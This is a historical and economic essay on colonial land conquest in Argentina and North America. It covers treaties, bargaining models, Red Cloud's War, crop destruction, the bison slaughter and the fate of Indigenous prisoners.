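- The army had a better rifle, though not a repeater. The Remington rolling block was a single-shot weapon that loaded at the breech, and a soldier could fire it several times as fast as a muzzle-loader, at targets well beyond the reach of a lance.
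- Telegraph lines let the frontier posts warn one another and Buenos Aires within minutes. A raiding party could once have outrun the news of its own arrival.
- Railways helped only up to the edge of the plains. Trains had reached Azul by 1876, but they didn't get to Bahía Blanca until 1884, so Roca's men did nearly all of the conquering on horseback.
- The land subscriptions brought in money before the fighting, at 400 pesos for a square league of 2,500 hectares, or 16 centavos a hectare.

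The land sales are probably the best evidence of why the bargain ended. Rations could protect existing ranches but not provide land for new ones. *Entre el malón, el comercio y la diplomacia* describes a government that now wanted large-scale farming with immigrant workers and had little interest in Indigenous people as producers. As land became more valuable, the damage from a malón became a reason to conquer the raiders instead of giving them rations.

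### The war in the mountains

Chile was taking Mapuche land at the same time. Its army advanced to the Malleco River in 1867, and its scorched-earth tactics over the next few years drove refugees across the Andes to the Ranquels and salineros. The refugees brought warriors, but their flight also meant that Calfucurá's allies were losing their own country. Chile completed its occupation in the early 1880s, while Argentina was advancing from the east.

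Argentine troops entered the manzaneros' territory in 1881, reached Lake Nahuel Huapi and withdrew before winter. They returned in late 1882. Delrio describes Argentine and Chilean soldiers occupying the mountain passes and building forts to control the movement of Indigenous people. For generations, families could escape one state by crossing into territory the other did not control, but the occupation of the passes closed that route. Namuncurá surrendered in 1884.

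Sayhueque held out longest, although he had been the government's most dependable ally. He had signed his own treaty in 1863 and refused to join Calfucurá in 1870. As late as 1878 Estanislao Zeballos, who wrote propaganda for the conquest, called him a very important ally. In December 1879 Barros, by then governor of Patagonia, told him that rations were over and that his people must settle down, join the National Guard and accept small farms. Sayhueque replied in May 1880 that he could do without rations if he could keep trading at Patagones. Troops invaded his territory in 1881 anyway. He surrendered in January 1885 with about 3,000 people.

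Sayhueque's alliance with the government gave his people perhaps twenty years of prosperity and a few more years of independence than Calfucurá's heirs had. It did not get them better terms once the government wanted their land. Namuncurá later wore an Argentine officer's uniform and Sayhueque became a rancher, but most of their followers fared worse.

### Deaths, prisoners and land

The War Ministry's report for 1879 listed 1,313 warriors killed, 1,271 warriors captured and a little over 10,500 other prisoners, mainly women and children. About 1,000 more people had submitted. The warriors killed or captured alone total 2,584, so the government's estimate of 1,800 to 2,000 fighters was too low, unless the army counted some men who were not warriors.

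The 1882–83 campaign in the Andes added more than 300 reported deaths and about 1,700 prisoners. Official figures for killings therefore come to roughly 1,700, excluding the other Patagonian campaigns and deaths from hunger, exposure or disease. If smallpox killed more people than combat did, as Christensen found, the total death toll was probably above 3,000, though nobody has a reliable upper limit.

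Estimates of how much land was conquered depend on how far south they extend. Zeballos wrote that reaching the Río Negro would gain 15,000 square leagues, about 40 million hectares. Totals above 60 million hectares include land farther south.

### Was it genocide?

Argentine historians disagree about whether these campaigns were a war or a genocide. According to Delrio, those who call them a war see them as the last stage of a much longer conflict, in which Indigenous soldiers also served in the national army. They object that calling the campaigns a genocide portrays Indigenous people as helpless victims and hides both their resistance and some people's decision to join the winners.

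Historians who call the conquest genocide put more weight on what happened after people surrendered. The state deported them, split up families, gave children to Argentine households that hid the children's origins, and sent many adults to forced labor. These historians argue that the state aimed to end the existence of these peoples as peoples. They accept that Indigenous people resisted, but ask what choices they really had. Pompeu (2018), in *Conquistar o deserto*, uses a third term, "ethnocide", which usually means the destruction of a people's culture.

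The United Nations convention of 1948 defines genocide by the intent to destroy a group "in whole or in part", and it lists the forcible transfer of children alongside killing, so neither the presence of Indigenous troops nor the fairly low number of combat deaths settles whether this was genocide. Intent is difficult to establish. In his letter of 1875, Roca treats killing the Indians and driving them across the river as equally acceptable, which suggests that he mainly wanted the land empty. But the army already had the land when officials handed out the children, so neither military need nor the wish for land explains that policy. The argument that this was genocide is therefore stronger for the treatment of prisoners than for the fighting.

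The accusation dates back to the campaigns themselves, when *La Nación*, the newspaper Mitre ran, accused Roca and his brother Rudecindo of crimes against humanity. Mitre was Roca's political opponent, but as president he had also paid Calfucurá's rations.

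## Treaties, land prices and rival powers in North America

When Roca doubted in 1875 that Argentina could buy its frontier, he was comparing it with the United States, which had been buying land from native nations for almost a century. American leaders preferred buying mainly because war cost more. George Washington told Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could gain nothing "but the Soil they live on", which the government could buy for less. His secretary of war, Henry Knox, gave Congress the same advice in 1790.

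Kades (2000), in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, argues that colonists and later the United States bought, bluffed, threatened or fought according to which was cheapest. War did great harm even to the winner. In King Philip's War of 1675–76, native New Englanders destroyed or damaged more than half of Plymouth Colony's towns and killed one in twelve of its men. Kades counts only two wars in New England's first century and three battles for the whole region north of the Ohio River. The Ohio count stops in 1794, so it omits Tippecanoe in 1811 and Black Hawk's War in 1832 and makes the conquest look more peaceful than it was. Still, governments usually acquired land by treaty.

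### Comparing a deal with a fight

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, turned this reasoning into an economic model. Each side estimates what it would get by fighting and refuses any deal that offers less. Because war destroys lives, crops and buildings, two sides that agree about the odds of winning should be able to find a price that leaves both better off than fighting would, as long as negotiating is easy.

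Suppose a tract is worth $100 to either side and a war would cost each side $20 (the figures are invented). If the settlers have a 70 percent chance of winning, fighting is worth $50 to them, which is $70 minus $20. Buying the tract for $50 would gain them the same amount, so they will pay at most $50. Fighting is worth $10 to the native side, so it will accept any price above $10.

| Situation | Most the settlers will pay | Least the native side will accept | Result |
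|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides give the settlers a 70 percent chance | $50 | $10 | Sale |
| The native side thinks its own chance is 60 percent | $50 | $40 | Sale |
| The same disagreement, but taxpayers cover the settlers' war costs | $30 | $40 | War |

In the second row, the two sides disagree about the odds, but war is expensive enough that they still make a deal. In the third row, they still disagree, but fighting costs the settlers nothing, so the settlers offer less and the bargain fails. If both sides had agreed about the odds, free soldiers would only have lowered the price. War in this example therefore requires both a disagreement and a subsidy.

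### Militias and the standing army

Anderson and McChesney compared how many treaties the United States signed with native peoples to how many battles it fought against them. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and the number of battles rose sharply after the Civil War as treaty-making stopped. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the mostly peaceful period earlier, to about 1830.

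Anderson and McChesney's main explanation is the move from militias to a standing army. Early settlers who wanted native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on neighbors, so they had a reason to negotiate. The Mexican War of 1846–48 left the country with a larger permanent army, and taxpayers everywhere paid for it. Officers also gained promotions from fighting. According to the Mises Institute's *The Standing Army*, an essay hostile to such armies, Anderson and McChesney estimated that the army of the Mexican War added almost 12 battles a year and the Civil War buildup about 25, after allowing for population growth and newly settled land.

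The idea that subsidies encourage war is sound, but militias and armies differed less than this account implies. Windisch (2018) finds that politicians and citizens had already come to accept a standing army in the 1790s, after native forces destroyed General Arthur St. Clair's expedition. Militias were not always self-financed, since History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* (2008) notes that settler paramilitaries drew federal money for raids on native villages. European taxpayers had been subsidizing colonial wars much earlier. In 1665, France sent 1,200 soldiers to the colony at Quebec, which had 3,215 people, and they campaigned against the Mohawks.

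The order of cause and effect is also uncertain. Congress may have enlarged the army because it expected to fight for the huge territory the United States had just taken from Mexico. The count of treaties also understates bargaining after 1871, when Congress banned new treaties with native nations, because officials went on negotiating similar documents that they called agreements.

### How buyers kept the price down

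In the first row of the table, any price between $10 and $50 would prevent a war. The United States got prices near the bottom of such ranges partly by preventing competition. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire native land, by purchase or just war. Colonial governments had followed similar rules since the 1600s.

Kades illustrates the effect with an example in which two buyers want two tracts of land that resells for $3 an acre. If they agree not to compete, each gets one tract at 2 cents an acre, but if they bid against each other, the price rises to $1. Each buyer is tempted to break the agreement and take both tracts, so private buyers would probably have ended up paying the higher price. Having a single legal buyer removed that temptation. Kades based these prices loosely on real ones. Native nations typically received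 about 2 cents an acre or less, and the government's minimum resale price was $2.

Native leaders understood how the rule restricting their land sales harmed them. In 1793 an alliance of nations north of the Ohio told American commissioners that the nations were free to sell their land "whenever and to whomever we please". They said money had no value to them and suggested that the United States give it to the poor settlers on their land so that the settlers could afford to leave.

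Government negotiators also bluffed, bribed and exploited divisions. In 1786 they hinted that they would attack the Shawnees, although Knox later admitted that the country was "utterly unable to maintain an Indian war". William Henry Harrison, the governor of Indiana Territory, would get one nation to sign away land that several shared. The others then had to sign too or risk getting nothing. In 1803 he obtained southern Illinois from the Kaskaskias, who by then numbered about thirty people.

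Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, put this pressure into a formal model. The settlers first choose a level of violence $\lambda$, which is at least 1 and includes threats and the disruption of food supplies. The native people choose how much to resist. The settlers then offer a payment $M$, and if the native people refuse it, the two sides go to war. The settlers win that war with probability

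$$p = 1 - \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

Let $B$ be the value of the land to the native people, and let $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, measure how much they value the settlers' goods and money. By the time the offer arrives, they have already suffered the violence and paid the cost of resisting, whatever they answer. They therefore compare only the payment, worth $\gamma M$, with their chance of keeping the land, worth $(1-p)B$ or $B/\lambda$. They accept if

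$$M \geq \frac{B}{\gamma\lambda}.$$

With $B = 60$ and $\gamma = 0.6$, the lowest acceptable payment is 100 when $\lambda = 1$. If the settlers raise $\lambda$ to 4, they would have a 75% chance of winning a war, and a payment of 25 is enough. The native people accept because refusing has become so dangerous, so their signature on a treaty is poor evidence of consent. If money has almost no value to them, as the 1793 alliance said, $\gamma$ is close to zero and almost no payment is large enough.

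In this model, resistance makes violence more expensive, so the settlers use less of it and the price of land rises. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo also state a condition under which coercion would increase the payment, but it requires $\lambda$ to be below 1, which their setup rules out, so coercion can never help the sellers.

The model is less useful for predicting wars. The settlers prefer buying whenever the land is worth at least $B/\gamma$ to them, however violent they have been. The final war adds nothing to what either side has already spent, so the model omits the savings from avoiding war that make peace attractive in Anderson and McChesney's model. The two models work best together because the costs of war explain why a deal happened and the earlier violence helps explain its price.

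Felix Cohen, a founder of American Indian law, took a kinder view. He pointed out that the United States kept paying for land in the 1790s, when its population east of the Mississippi was at least twenty times the native population there. According to an Independent Institute essay, payments totaled some $800 million by the twentieth century, or about 42 cents an acre if spread over the 1.9 billion acres of the lower forty-eight states. The government may have paid out of fairness or to avoid an expensive war, and the evidence on prices favors the second explanation. Wood (1992) studied treaties in *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis that Anderson supervised, and concluded that the government used its military superiority to pay less.

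### The Acadians and the Mi'kmaq

French colonists called Acadians began settling in Mi'kmaq country around the Bay of Fundy, in what are now Nova Scotia and New Brunswick, in 1605. The two peoples lived side by side for more than a century with almost no violence. *Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso 2020) reports that the Acadian population grew from 500 in 1671 to 16,000 in 1755. The Mi'kmaq population fell from perhaps 3,000 or more before contact to about 2,200–2,500 by the mid-eighteenth century. The Acadians were well armed and outnumbered the Mi'kmaq, yet they didn't try to drive them out.

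Candela and Geloso attribute this peace mainly to the weakness of the state. France and Britain took turns claiming Acadia but sent few officials and little military help, so Acadians who started a war would have had to fight it themselves. Acadians ran their affairs through parish assemblies that sought near-unanimous agreement, and Mi'kmaw leaders also needed unanimity to go to war. A few people who stood to profit therefore could not easily commit everyone else to war.

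The Acadians' choice of land seems at least as important. They farmed coastal marshes, which they drained with earth dykes about five feet high. Wooden gates in the dykes let fresh water out and kept the sea from entering. The Mi'kmaq kept the wooded uplands and valleys, where they preferred to hunt. Acadians also bought furs from them to sell in Europe and New England. Candela and Geloso treat the dykes as a commitment to peace, since nobody would build something so expensive and easy to wreck while planning to raid the neighbors. But the dykes also let the settlers expand for generations without taking much land that the Mi'kmaq used.

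Comparing the Acadians with later colonists supports this. In 1749 the British founded Halifax on Mi'kmaw land, and their governor soon offered a bounty for Mi'kmaw scalps. The Mi'kmaq had been on good terms with the Acadians, but the new colonists wanted Mi'kmaw land and had an empire to defend them. Good relations with the Mi'kmaq could not protect the Acadians either. In 1755 British forces deported at least 7,000 of them, partly because colonists in Nova Scotia and New England wanted their farms.

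### Furs and rival empires

Fur traders needed native people to trap animals and prepare skins, which gave them some of the leverage that workers had in extractive colonies. Kades suggests that this is one reason the French, who lived largely by the fur trade, had better relations with native nations than British farmers did. But trade alone didn't secure peace. According to Candela and Geloso, violence was frequent in the larger fur regions, which produced more than twenty times as many furs as Acadia. Trappers also depleted the animals, and once a nation's beaver were gone, it had little left to withhold from traders.

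Rivalry between empires gave native nations a choice of suppliers and allies. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy in what is now New York, used this rivalry especially well. They had been allies of the English since the mid-seventeenth century through agreements called the Covenant Chain. *Diplomatic and Military Relations, American Indian* credits these agreements with bringing some stability to the Northeast and preparing the way for Haudenosaunee dominance over other nations there. In 1701 the confederacy also made peace with France and promised to stay neutral in its wars with England. Each empire now risked pushing the Haudenosaunee toward the other if it mistreated them.

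Farther southwest, the Comanche dealt with both the Spanish and the French for decades. Macmillan's *Indian Wars and the Collapse of Comanchería* describes the empire they built by trading horses, hides, guns and captives. Around the Great Lakes, the historian Richard White describes a "middle ground" in which native people and Europeans accommodated each other because neither side could get its way by force.

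France left mainland North America in 1763, after losing the Seven Years' War. It gave Britain Canada and its claims east of the Mississippi, while Spain received Louisiana. The nations around the Great Lakes had not been defeated and had no part in the treaty. With no French competitor left, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts of gunpowder and other goods that those nations expected from an ally. They attacked that spring, beginning Pontiac's War, and took most of the British forts in the region and killed or captured about 2,000 colonists. The British banned settlement west of the Appalachians, at least on paper, and restored the gifts, just as raids led to renewed payments on the Argentine frontier.

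American independence created a new rivalry between Britain and the United States. The British gave up the region south of the Great Lakes in 1783 without consulting the native nations who lived there, but kept several forts in it until 1796 and supplied those nations with goods. In 1791 a native alliance killed more than 600 American soldiers under Arthur St. Clair, one of the worst defeats the US Army ever suffered. The alliance then split over whether to negotiate. When an American army beat its warriors at Fallen Timbers in 1794, the garrison of a nearby British fort refused to let the warriors in. The next year the allied nations gave up most of what is now Ohio.

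British support returned in the War of 1812, when the Shawnee leader Tecumseh helped the British capture Detroit. He died in battle in 1813. At the peace talks in 1814, British negotiators first demanded a native territory between the United States and Canada, then dropped the idea. The treaty required the United States to restore the lands its native enemies had held in 1811, but Britain never enforced this. After 1815, Britain wanted trade and quiet borders with the Americans. Spain agreed to give up Florida in 1819, which removed the last European rival from the Southeast.

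The southeastern nations could no longer threaten to join an enemy of the United States, and by the 1830s the government was removing them. It is difficult to measure how much the loss of allies contributed to their removal, because the settler population was also growing quickly in those years. The alliances had never been dependable. In 1783, 1794 and 1814, Britain abandoned native allies when helping them would have risked a war or delayed a peace.

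### Red Cloud's War

The Lakota of the northern plains had no European ally, but they won a war against the United States in the 1860s. In 1866 American officials met the Lakota at Fort Laramie to ask for permission to use the Bozeman Trail, a route to the Montana goldfields. The trail crossed the Powder River country, hunting grounds that the Lakota had recently taken from the Crow. During the talks, soldiers arrived to build forts along the trail, and Red Cloud, an Oglala Lakota leader, walked out.

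Lakota, Northern Cheyenne and Arapaho warriors attacked wagon trains and the parties that cut wood for the forts. On 21 December 1866 they lured Captain William Fetterman and eighty other men out of Fort Phil Kearny and killed them all. The attacks made the trail almost useless to civilians, and the government decided to abandon it. The government lost little, since the Union Pacific Railroad, under construction farther south, would soon give miners an easier way to reach Montana.

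Red Cloud guarded against the risk that the Americans would break their word by refusing to sign a treaty until the soldiers had left. The army abandoned the forts in the summer of 1868, and he signed in November. The Fort Laramie treaty reserved for the Lakota what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri River, including the Black Hills. It also barred settlers from the Powder River country without Lakota consent. No later sale of reservation land would be valid unless three-quarters of the adult men signed it. The Lakota could hunt outside the reservation as long as there were enough bison, but commercial hunters were about to destroy the herds.

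In 1874 an army expedition under George Armstrong Custer found gold in the Black Hills. Miners rushed in, and at first the army removed some. In 1875 the government offered $6 million for the hills, and the Lakota refused. President Ulysses Grant then secretly decided to stop keeping miners out. Officials ordered Lakota bands in the hunting grounds to report to the reservation agencies by the end of January 1876, and the army went to war with those that didn't. In June the Lakota and their allies killed Custer and more than 200 of his men at the Little Bighorn.

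Congress responded in August by cutting off rations to the Lakota on the reservation until they gave up the Black Hills. Only about a tenth of the adult men signed, far fewer than the treaty required, but in February 1877 Congress took the land anyway. The Lakota later fought the seizure in court. The sequence fits Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's account of coercion well. The Lakota had refused an offer of $6 million, but a few signed in return for food after the government cut off their rations.

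### Whether any promise could have held

The Lakota faced a commitment problem because American power was still growing. Such a problem can make war rational even when the stronger side offers everything it can today.

Suppose a territory is worth 100 to either side this decade and 900 over all later decades (these figures are also invented). A native nation has a 50 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance ten years later. Each side loses 20 by fighting, and the war settles ownership permanently. Fighting now is worth 480 to the native nation, which is half of 1,000, minus 20. If it keeps the peace, it gets the 100 from this decade, but the settlers can then expect 790 from a war over the remaining 900, so they will leave it no more than 110. Peace is therefore worth at most 210 to the native nation. The settlers would gladly promise more than that to prevent a war,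 but the native nation has no reason to believe they would keep the promise once they were stronger.

In the example, a victory lasts, but the Lakota could not win a lasting victory. They numbered perhaps 20,000 and could make a trail too dangerous to use, but they could not stop a country of 38 million people from sending another army later. Fighting early won them better terms, but the growth in American power that had made the promise doubtful also threatened anything they won in battle.

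Some safeguards in the 1868 treaty were sensible. Red Cloud refused to sign until the army left, so he got at least one concession before signing. The three-quarters rule was a good defense against purchases like Harrison's from a few willing signers, but enforcing it depended on the government that wanted the land. *Great Power Competition for North America* describes an earlier "permanent Indian frontier", a firm boundary between the two peoples that also failed to last.

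A government that has to keep making treaties will sometimes honor them to protect its reputation. That restraint weakened as the number of independent native nations fell, because breaking a treaty put fewer future ones at risk for the United States. A strong foreign power willing to fight to enforce the treaties might have helped, but Britain had shown in 1814 that it was not willing. The Lakota might have kept the Black Hills longer if nobody had found gold there, though farmers and ranchers would probably have wanted other parts of the reservation before long.

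Treaty promises lasted longest when they were easy to keep. The United States still sends cloth to the Haudenosaunee every year under the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua. In the treaty, the United States also promised the Senecas, a Haudenosaunee nation, that it would never claim or disturb their land, but in the 1960s it flooded about 10,000 acres of that land by building the Kinzua Dam.

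## Settler numbers and the destruction of food supplies

The palawa and the Lakota both won fights against stronger enemies but still lost their land. Colonizers could take it without winning battles because new colonists replaced those whom warriors killed or frightened away, while armies and hunters destroyed the food that the warriors' families lived on.

### How many settlers the raids would have had to stop

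Suppose $P$ settlers live in a colony and their number grows by a fraction $g$ each year. The colony gains $gP$ people a year, so raiders can hold it level only if

$$K + L + D = gP,$$

where $K$ is the number of settlers they kill in a year, $L$ is the number who leave out of fear, and $D$ is the number of would-be immigrants who stay away. If $g$ comes from a colony already at war, it reflects the losses from existing raids, and $gP$ is the additional loss that the raiders would have needed to cause.

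Tasmania had 12,313 colonists in 1824 and about 22,000 in 1830, if the 2,200 men of the Black Line were a tenth of the population. The colony therefore grew by about 10 percent a year, or 1,600 people on average. The palawa killed about 219 colonists in the whole war, roughly the number the colony gained every seven weeks. To stop the growth, the roughly 1,000 palawa living in the east in 1824, including children and old people, would have had to remove more than one colonist each per year.

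Relative to population growth, colonist losses were only a little higher on the frontier alone. About half of the casualties died, so the whole war killed 1.5 to 3 percent of frontier colonists. At 10 percent annual growth, the frontier could replace them in less than four months. In 1815, when the colony was much smaller but growing by more than 20 percent a year, preventing growth would have required stopping about 450 people in the first year.

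Kentucky's population kept growing despite heavy losses to raids. Shawnees and other nations from north of the Ohio River attacked its farms and the boats bringing settlers down the river. Harry Innes, a federal judge in Kentucky, told Henry Knox in 1790 that they had killed or captured more than 1,500 people since late 1783, or over 200 a year. The US census counted 73,677 people in Kentucky in 1790 and 220,955 in 1800, an increase of 11.6 percent a year. At that rate, the population grew by about 8,500 in the first year, nearly forty times the annual losses Innes reported.

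The raiders' best chance was to deter immigrants, because one killing could frighten many families. The United States population was growing by about 3 percent a year, mostly through births. At that rate, Kentucky's settlers would still have increased by some 2,200 a year if raids had kept every newcomer out, but this was only about a quarter of their actual growth.

Cheap land attracted people even to places that raiders had recently burned. *Retribution in Pennsylvania* (Zellers-Frederick, 2025) describes a wave of new settlers reaching Pennsylvania's northern frontier in the spring of 1780, less than two years after destructive raids on the Wyoming Valley there. In Tasmania, the palawa speared shepherds, but such attacks could deter only free settlers from coming, because convicts had no choice.

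Raids emptied some districts. By the end of the Revolutionary War, almost every settlement between Schenectady and the Genesee River in New York had been burned, including Indigenous towns. *The Sullivan Campaign* (Folts 1979) finds that the settlers soon resumed their expansion because they had huge reserves of people and wealth. Red Cloud's War kept settlers out of the Powder River country for about eight years, and the Pueblos kept the Spanish out of New Mexico for twelve.

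The longest-lasting case was in southern Chile, where between 1598 and 1604 the Mapuche destroyed the Spanish towns south of the Biobío River or forced the Spanish to abandon them. The Mapuche held most of that land until the 1860s, apart from a few outposts such as Valdivia. As in New Mexico, the colonists had lived largely off Indigenous labor, so there were few of them to drive out and few others waiting to replace them.

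### Attacking food instead of warriors

Even when warriors avoided battle, an army could march through their farmland in late summer and destroy the year's crops when it was too late to replant. The warriors might get through the winter on very little food, but their children and parents could not. The men then had to hunt for their families or take them somewhere with food, which left less time for raiding. Herders depended on pasture in a similar way, and Alsina exploited this when he occupied the salineros' winter pasture at Carhué.

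In 1779 the Continental Army tried to destroy the food supplies of the Haudenosaunee, most of whom had sided with Britain in the Revolutionary War. On 31 May, George Washington ordered Major General John Sullivan to destroy their settlements completely and take as many prisoners as possible, of every age and sex. He thought it essential to "ruin their crops now in the ground and prevent their planting more".

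Sullivan's men marched all night to surprise the town of Chemung in August 1779 and found it empty. They burned it and destroyed its corn, beans, potatoes, squashes and watermelons. Journal of the American Revolution's *The 1779 Invasion of Iroquoia* (2025) quotes Ensign Daniel Gookin, who noticed that the people there planted "with as much exactness as any farmer". The expedition fought only two significant engagements, but its 4,000 soldiers destroyed more than forty towns, many orchards and, by the usual estimate, 160,000 bushels of corn.

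The soldiers' estimate of 160,000 bushels of corn may be too high. About nine bushels of shelled corn contain enough calories to feed an adult for a year. By the end of 1779, more than 5,000 refugees had gathered at Fort Niagara, a British post on Lake Ontario, and 160,000 bushels would have fed all of them for over three years. The soldiers may have measured corn on the cob, which takes up about twice as much room, or exaggerated.

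Snow lay more than five feet deep in many places that winter, and many deer died. The refugees depended almost entirely on unreliable British supplies, and some starved.

The attack failed to stop the raids. In February 1780 the Mohawk leader Joseph Brant left Niagara with more than 200 warriors, and over the next ten months between 400 and 900 Indigenous and Loyalist fighters attacked settlements in New York and Pennsylvania. In June 1780 James Madison concluded that Sullivan had angered the Haudenosaunee more than he had frightened or disabled them. The Seneca chief Sayenqueraghta said that his people had lost their country in order to protect their women and children, and that they did not consider themselves beaten.

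William Maclay, a Pennsylvania politician, wrote that the Americans could not get peace as long as the British at Niagara supplied the Haudenosaunee. Destroying crops can defeat people who have no other source of food, but the Haudenosaunee could get food from the British. By the time Britain made peace in 1783, the burned Haudenosaunee towns had lost many of their people, while the burned American settlements could draw more people from the rest of the country.

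### The end of the bison

The nations of the Great Plains that relied on wild bison, or American buffalo, for food had no ally who could replace it. Bison also supplied clothing, tents and tools. People dried the meat and mixed it with fat and berries to make pemmican, which kept for years.

Taylor (2007), in *Buffalo Hunt*, estimates that North America had 25 to 30 million bison before European contact. Settlers took more than a century to eliminate the herds east of the Mississippi. There were 10 to 15 million bison left in 1865, nearly all of them on the Great Plains. By the late 1880s, fewer than 100 wild bison survived in the Plains states.

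Before 1870, hunters had little reason to kill bison on this scale. They could sell the thick winter coat as a robe, but Indigenous women had to tan each one slowly, using the animal's brains and fat. Summer hides were worthless, although the herds were easiest to shoot in summer, when they gathered in the open. Around 1871, tanners in England and Germany found a cheap way to turn bison hides into tough leather, which manufacturers used for machine belts and soldiers' boots. Hunters could now sell hides taken anywhere and in any month.

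Nobody counted the bison that hunters killed, so Taylor estimated the number from trade records. He took all US hide exports, subtracted the number that probably came from cattle, and treated the rest as bison hides. This gave about 6 million exported bison hides between 1871 and 1883. Because hunters ruined many hides and lost many wounded animals, that figure implies that they killed almost 9 million bison.

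He also checked the import records of other countries. During the slaughter of the southern herd in the 1870s, the American share of raw hides entering Britain and France rose by four or five percentage points from a very low level. It did not rise in Canada, where there is no sign that tanners could use bison hides. The extra exports are therefore unlikely to have come from a general boom in American cattle hides.

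The replacement calculation applies to bison too. Taylor assumes that the Plains could support 15 million of them and that a small herd with plenty of grass would grow by 20 percent a year. On those assumptions, the herd could replace at most about 750,000 kills a year. Richard Irving Dodge, an army officer, estimated that hunters killed almost 3.5 million bison in Kansas alone from 1872 to 1874, or more than a million a year. Hunters wiped out the southern herd by 1879 and the much smaller northern herd by about 1883.

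Stoneberg Holt (2019), in *Response to "A Rebuttal to 'Reinterpreting the 1882 Bison Population Collapse'"*, disputes that hunting could have killed so many bison, because the recorded kills are millions short of the accepted herd size. Taylor's export figures reduce that gap, but his total of nine million is still less than a herd of 10 to 15 million that was also producing calves. However, his total leaves out hides that Americans used at home and animals killed only for robes or meat.

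### Railways and the army

Railways carried hunters in and hides out, but they did not start the slaughter. The Union Pacific reached Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 1867, about five years before the hide boom. Its line split the bison into southern and northern herds, and the animals learned to avoid the tracks. In Canada the bison disappeared before the western railways were built. The Spatial History Project's *Railroaded* cites William Dobak's research there as evidence that railways were not essential to the destruction.

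It is less clear how far the US government intended the destruction of the bison. Columbus Delano, the secretary of the interior, wrote in 1873 that he "would not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo", because it would make Indians depend on farming. The next year, Congress passed a bill that would have let only Indians kill female bison on federal land, but President Grant let it lapse unsigned. Generals such as William Tecumseh Sherman welcomed the slaughter because they expected it to weaken resistance.

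Taylor (2007) calls the army "innocent." He attributes the killing of the bison to the price of hides and argues that a government with few officials on the Plains could hardly have enforced a hunting law. But in the published version, Taylor (2011) holds European demand and American policy failure jointly responsible.

In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (2023), Feir, Gillezeau and Jones put more blame on the army. They cite research showing that generals encouraged their men to kill bison for food, sport or practice, and a claim that soldiers drove herds south toward the hide hunters. They note that the northern herd yielded far fewer exported hides than the southern one, perhaps because soldiers there killed animals without selling the skins. However, the northern herd was smaller to begin with, and the robe trade had been reducing it for decades.

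The army probably did most of its damage to the herds by defeating the people who protected them. In 1874 hide hunters moved into country that a treaty of 1867 had reserved for the Comanche and their allies. The Comanche attacked them at Adobe Walls, in northern Texas, but by 1875 the army had crushed the resistance, which opened the rest of the southern herd to hunters. Farther north, fear of the Lakota kept most hide hunters away until the late 1870s, when the army defeated the Lakota. They held their last bison hunt in 1882. Taylor reports both campaigns, and because of them "innocent" is the wrong word for the army, even if no general planned the extermination.

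### What losing the bison did to people

Feir and colleagues measured the effects of the rapid bison slaughter using the heights of about 15,000 Native Americans, which the anthropologist Franz Boas's team recorded from around 1890 to 1903. Children who go hungry often become shorter adults, so height is a rough record of early nutrition. Feir and colleagues classed a nation as exposed if its territory overlapped the area of the slaughter and bison was one of its main foods. This excluded the Mandan, who lived among bison but mostly farmed.

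Feir and colleagues measure how height changed between people of bison nations born before and after the bison disappeared, which they date to 1886 to allow for stored pemmican. They then subtract the change over the same years in nations that had never relied on bison, which removes anything that affected both groups equally. They also adjust for age, sex, wars, railways, land cessions and the density of settlers nearby.

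Before the slaughter of the bison, people in bison nations were about 2.7 centimeters taller than other Native Americans and among the tallest people in the world. Among those born afterward, average height fell by up to 2.9 centimeters relative to other Native Americans, which eliminated the advantage. The true harm was probably greater, because Boas could measure only survivors, and the children who died had probably been among the worst fed. His sample may not represent every nation well, and the year-by-year estimates are imprecise. But the two groups' heights had followed similar trends before the slaughter, which supports the conclusion that the loss of the bison caused the decline.

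In the published version of their paper, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2024) report that by the early twentieth century, child mortality was 16 percentage points higher in bison nations than in other nations, and people were 19 percentage points less likely to report an occupation. Income per person has been about 25 percent lower, on average, since the later twentieth century. These figures come from comparing different nations after the event, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the height data. Nations with better access to credit in 1870 recovered more because they could move into other kinds of work. Most people also needed an official's permission to leave their reservation, so they couldn't freely move to where the jobs were.

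### Why an extractive ruler pays for these methods

Suppose a district harvests 1,000 sacks of grain a year and pays 200 of them in tribute. A ruler who burns the crop to punish a rebellion loses that year's 200 sacks. If a quarter of the people then die or flee, the ruler also loses about 50 sacks a year until the population recovers. A settler government that collected no tribute from the district would lose no income and could sell the empty fields.

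An extractive ruler also loses tribute and labor by bringing in settlers. In Spanish America, a Spanish farmer who took over a villager's land owed neither tribute nor service in the mines, and the displaced villager had less to pay his own tribute.

Some extractive rulers have destroyed food supplies even though they needed the population's labor. In German East Africa, now mainland Tanzania, officials forced people to grow cotton for export, and in 1905 many rose against this in the Maji Maji rebellion. German troops burned villages and crops until the resistance ended in 1907. Estimates of the dead range from 75,000 to 300,000, most of them victims of famine.

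Once the bison were gone from the Plains, the United States had to pay to feed people on the reservations or let them starve, and in the early 1880s rations were often inadequate or missing altogether. But the people who needed those rations could no longer feed themselves through a long war, and Congress had already used rations to force the surrender of the Black Hills.

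## Settlers who took both land and labor

Some conquerors emptied native people's land and then put the survivors to work. Unlike the Indians and enslaved Africans whom Wolfe compared, the native peoples of Argentina, California and German South West Africa (now Namibia) had both land and labor that colonizers wanted. These cases help show whether useful work could protect people from colonizers who also wanted their land.

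### Prisoners of the Conquest of the Desert

The Argentine army invaded the pampas and Patagonia for land, but it also took thousands of prisoners. Officials considered putting them in farming colonies or reserves, then decided to divide them among employers, households and the armed forces. *Servicios extraordinarios* (Allemandi 2019) finds that more than 5,000 Indigenous people passed through Buenos Aires for distribution between 1878 and 1885. That is over a third of the 13,500 or so prisoners the army reported taking in the south, although some of the 5,000 came from the Gran Chaco, a northern lowland the army was also invading.

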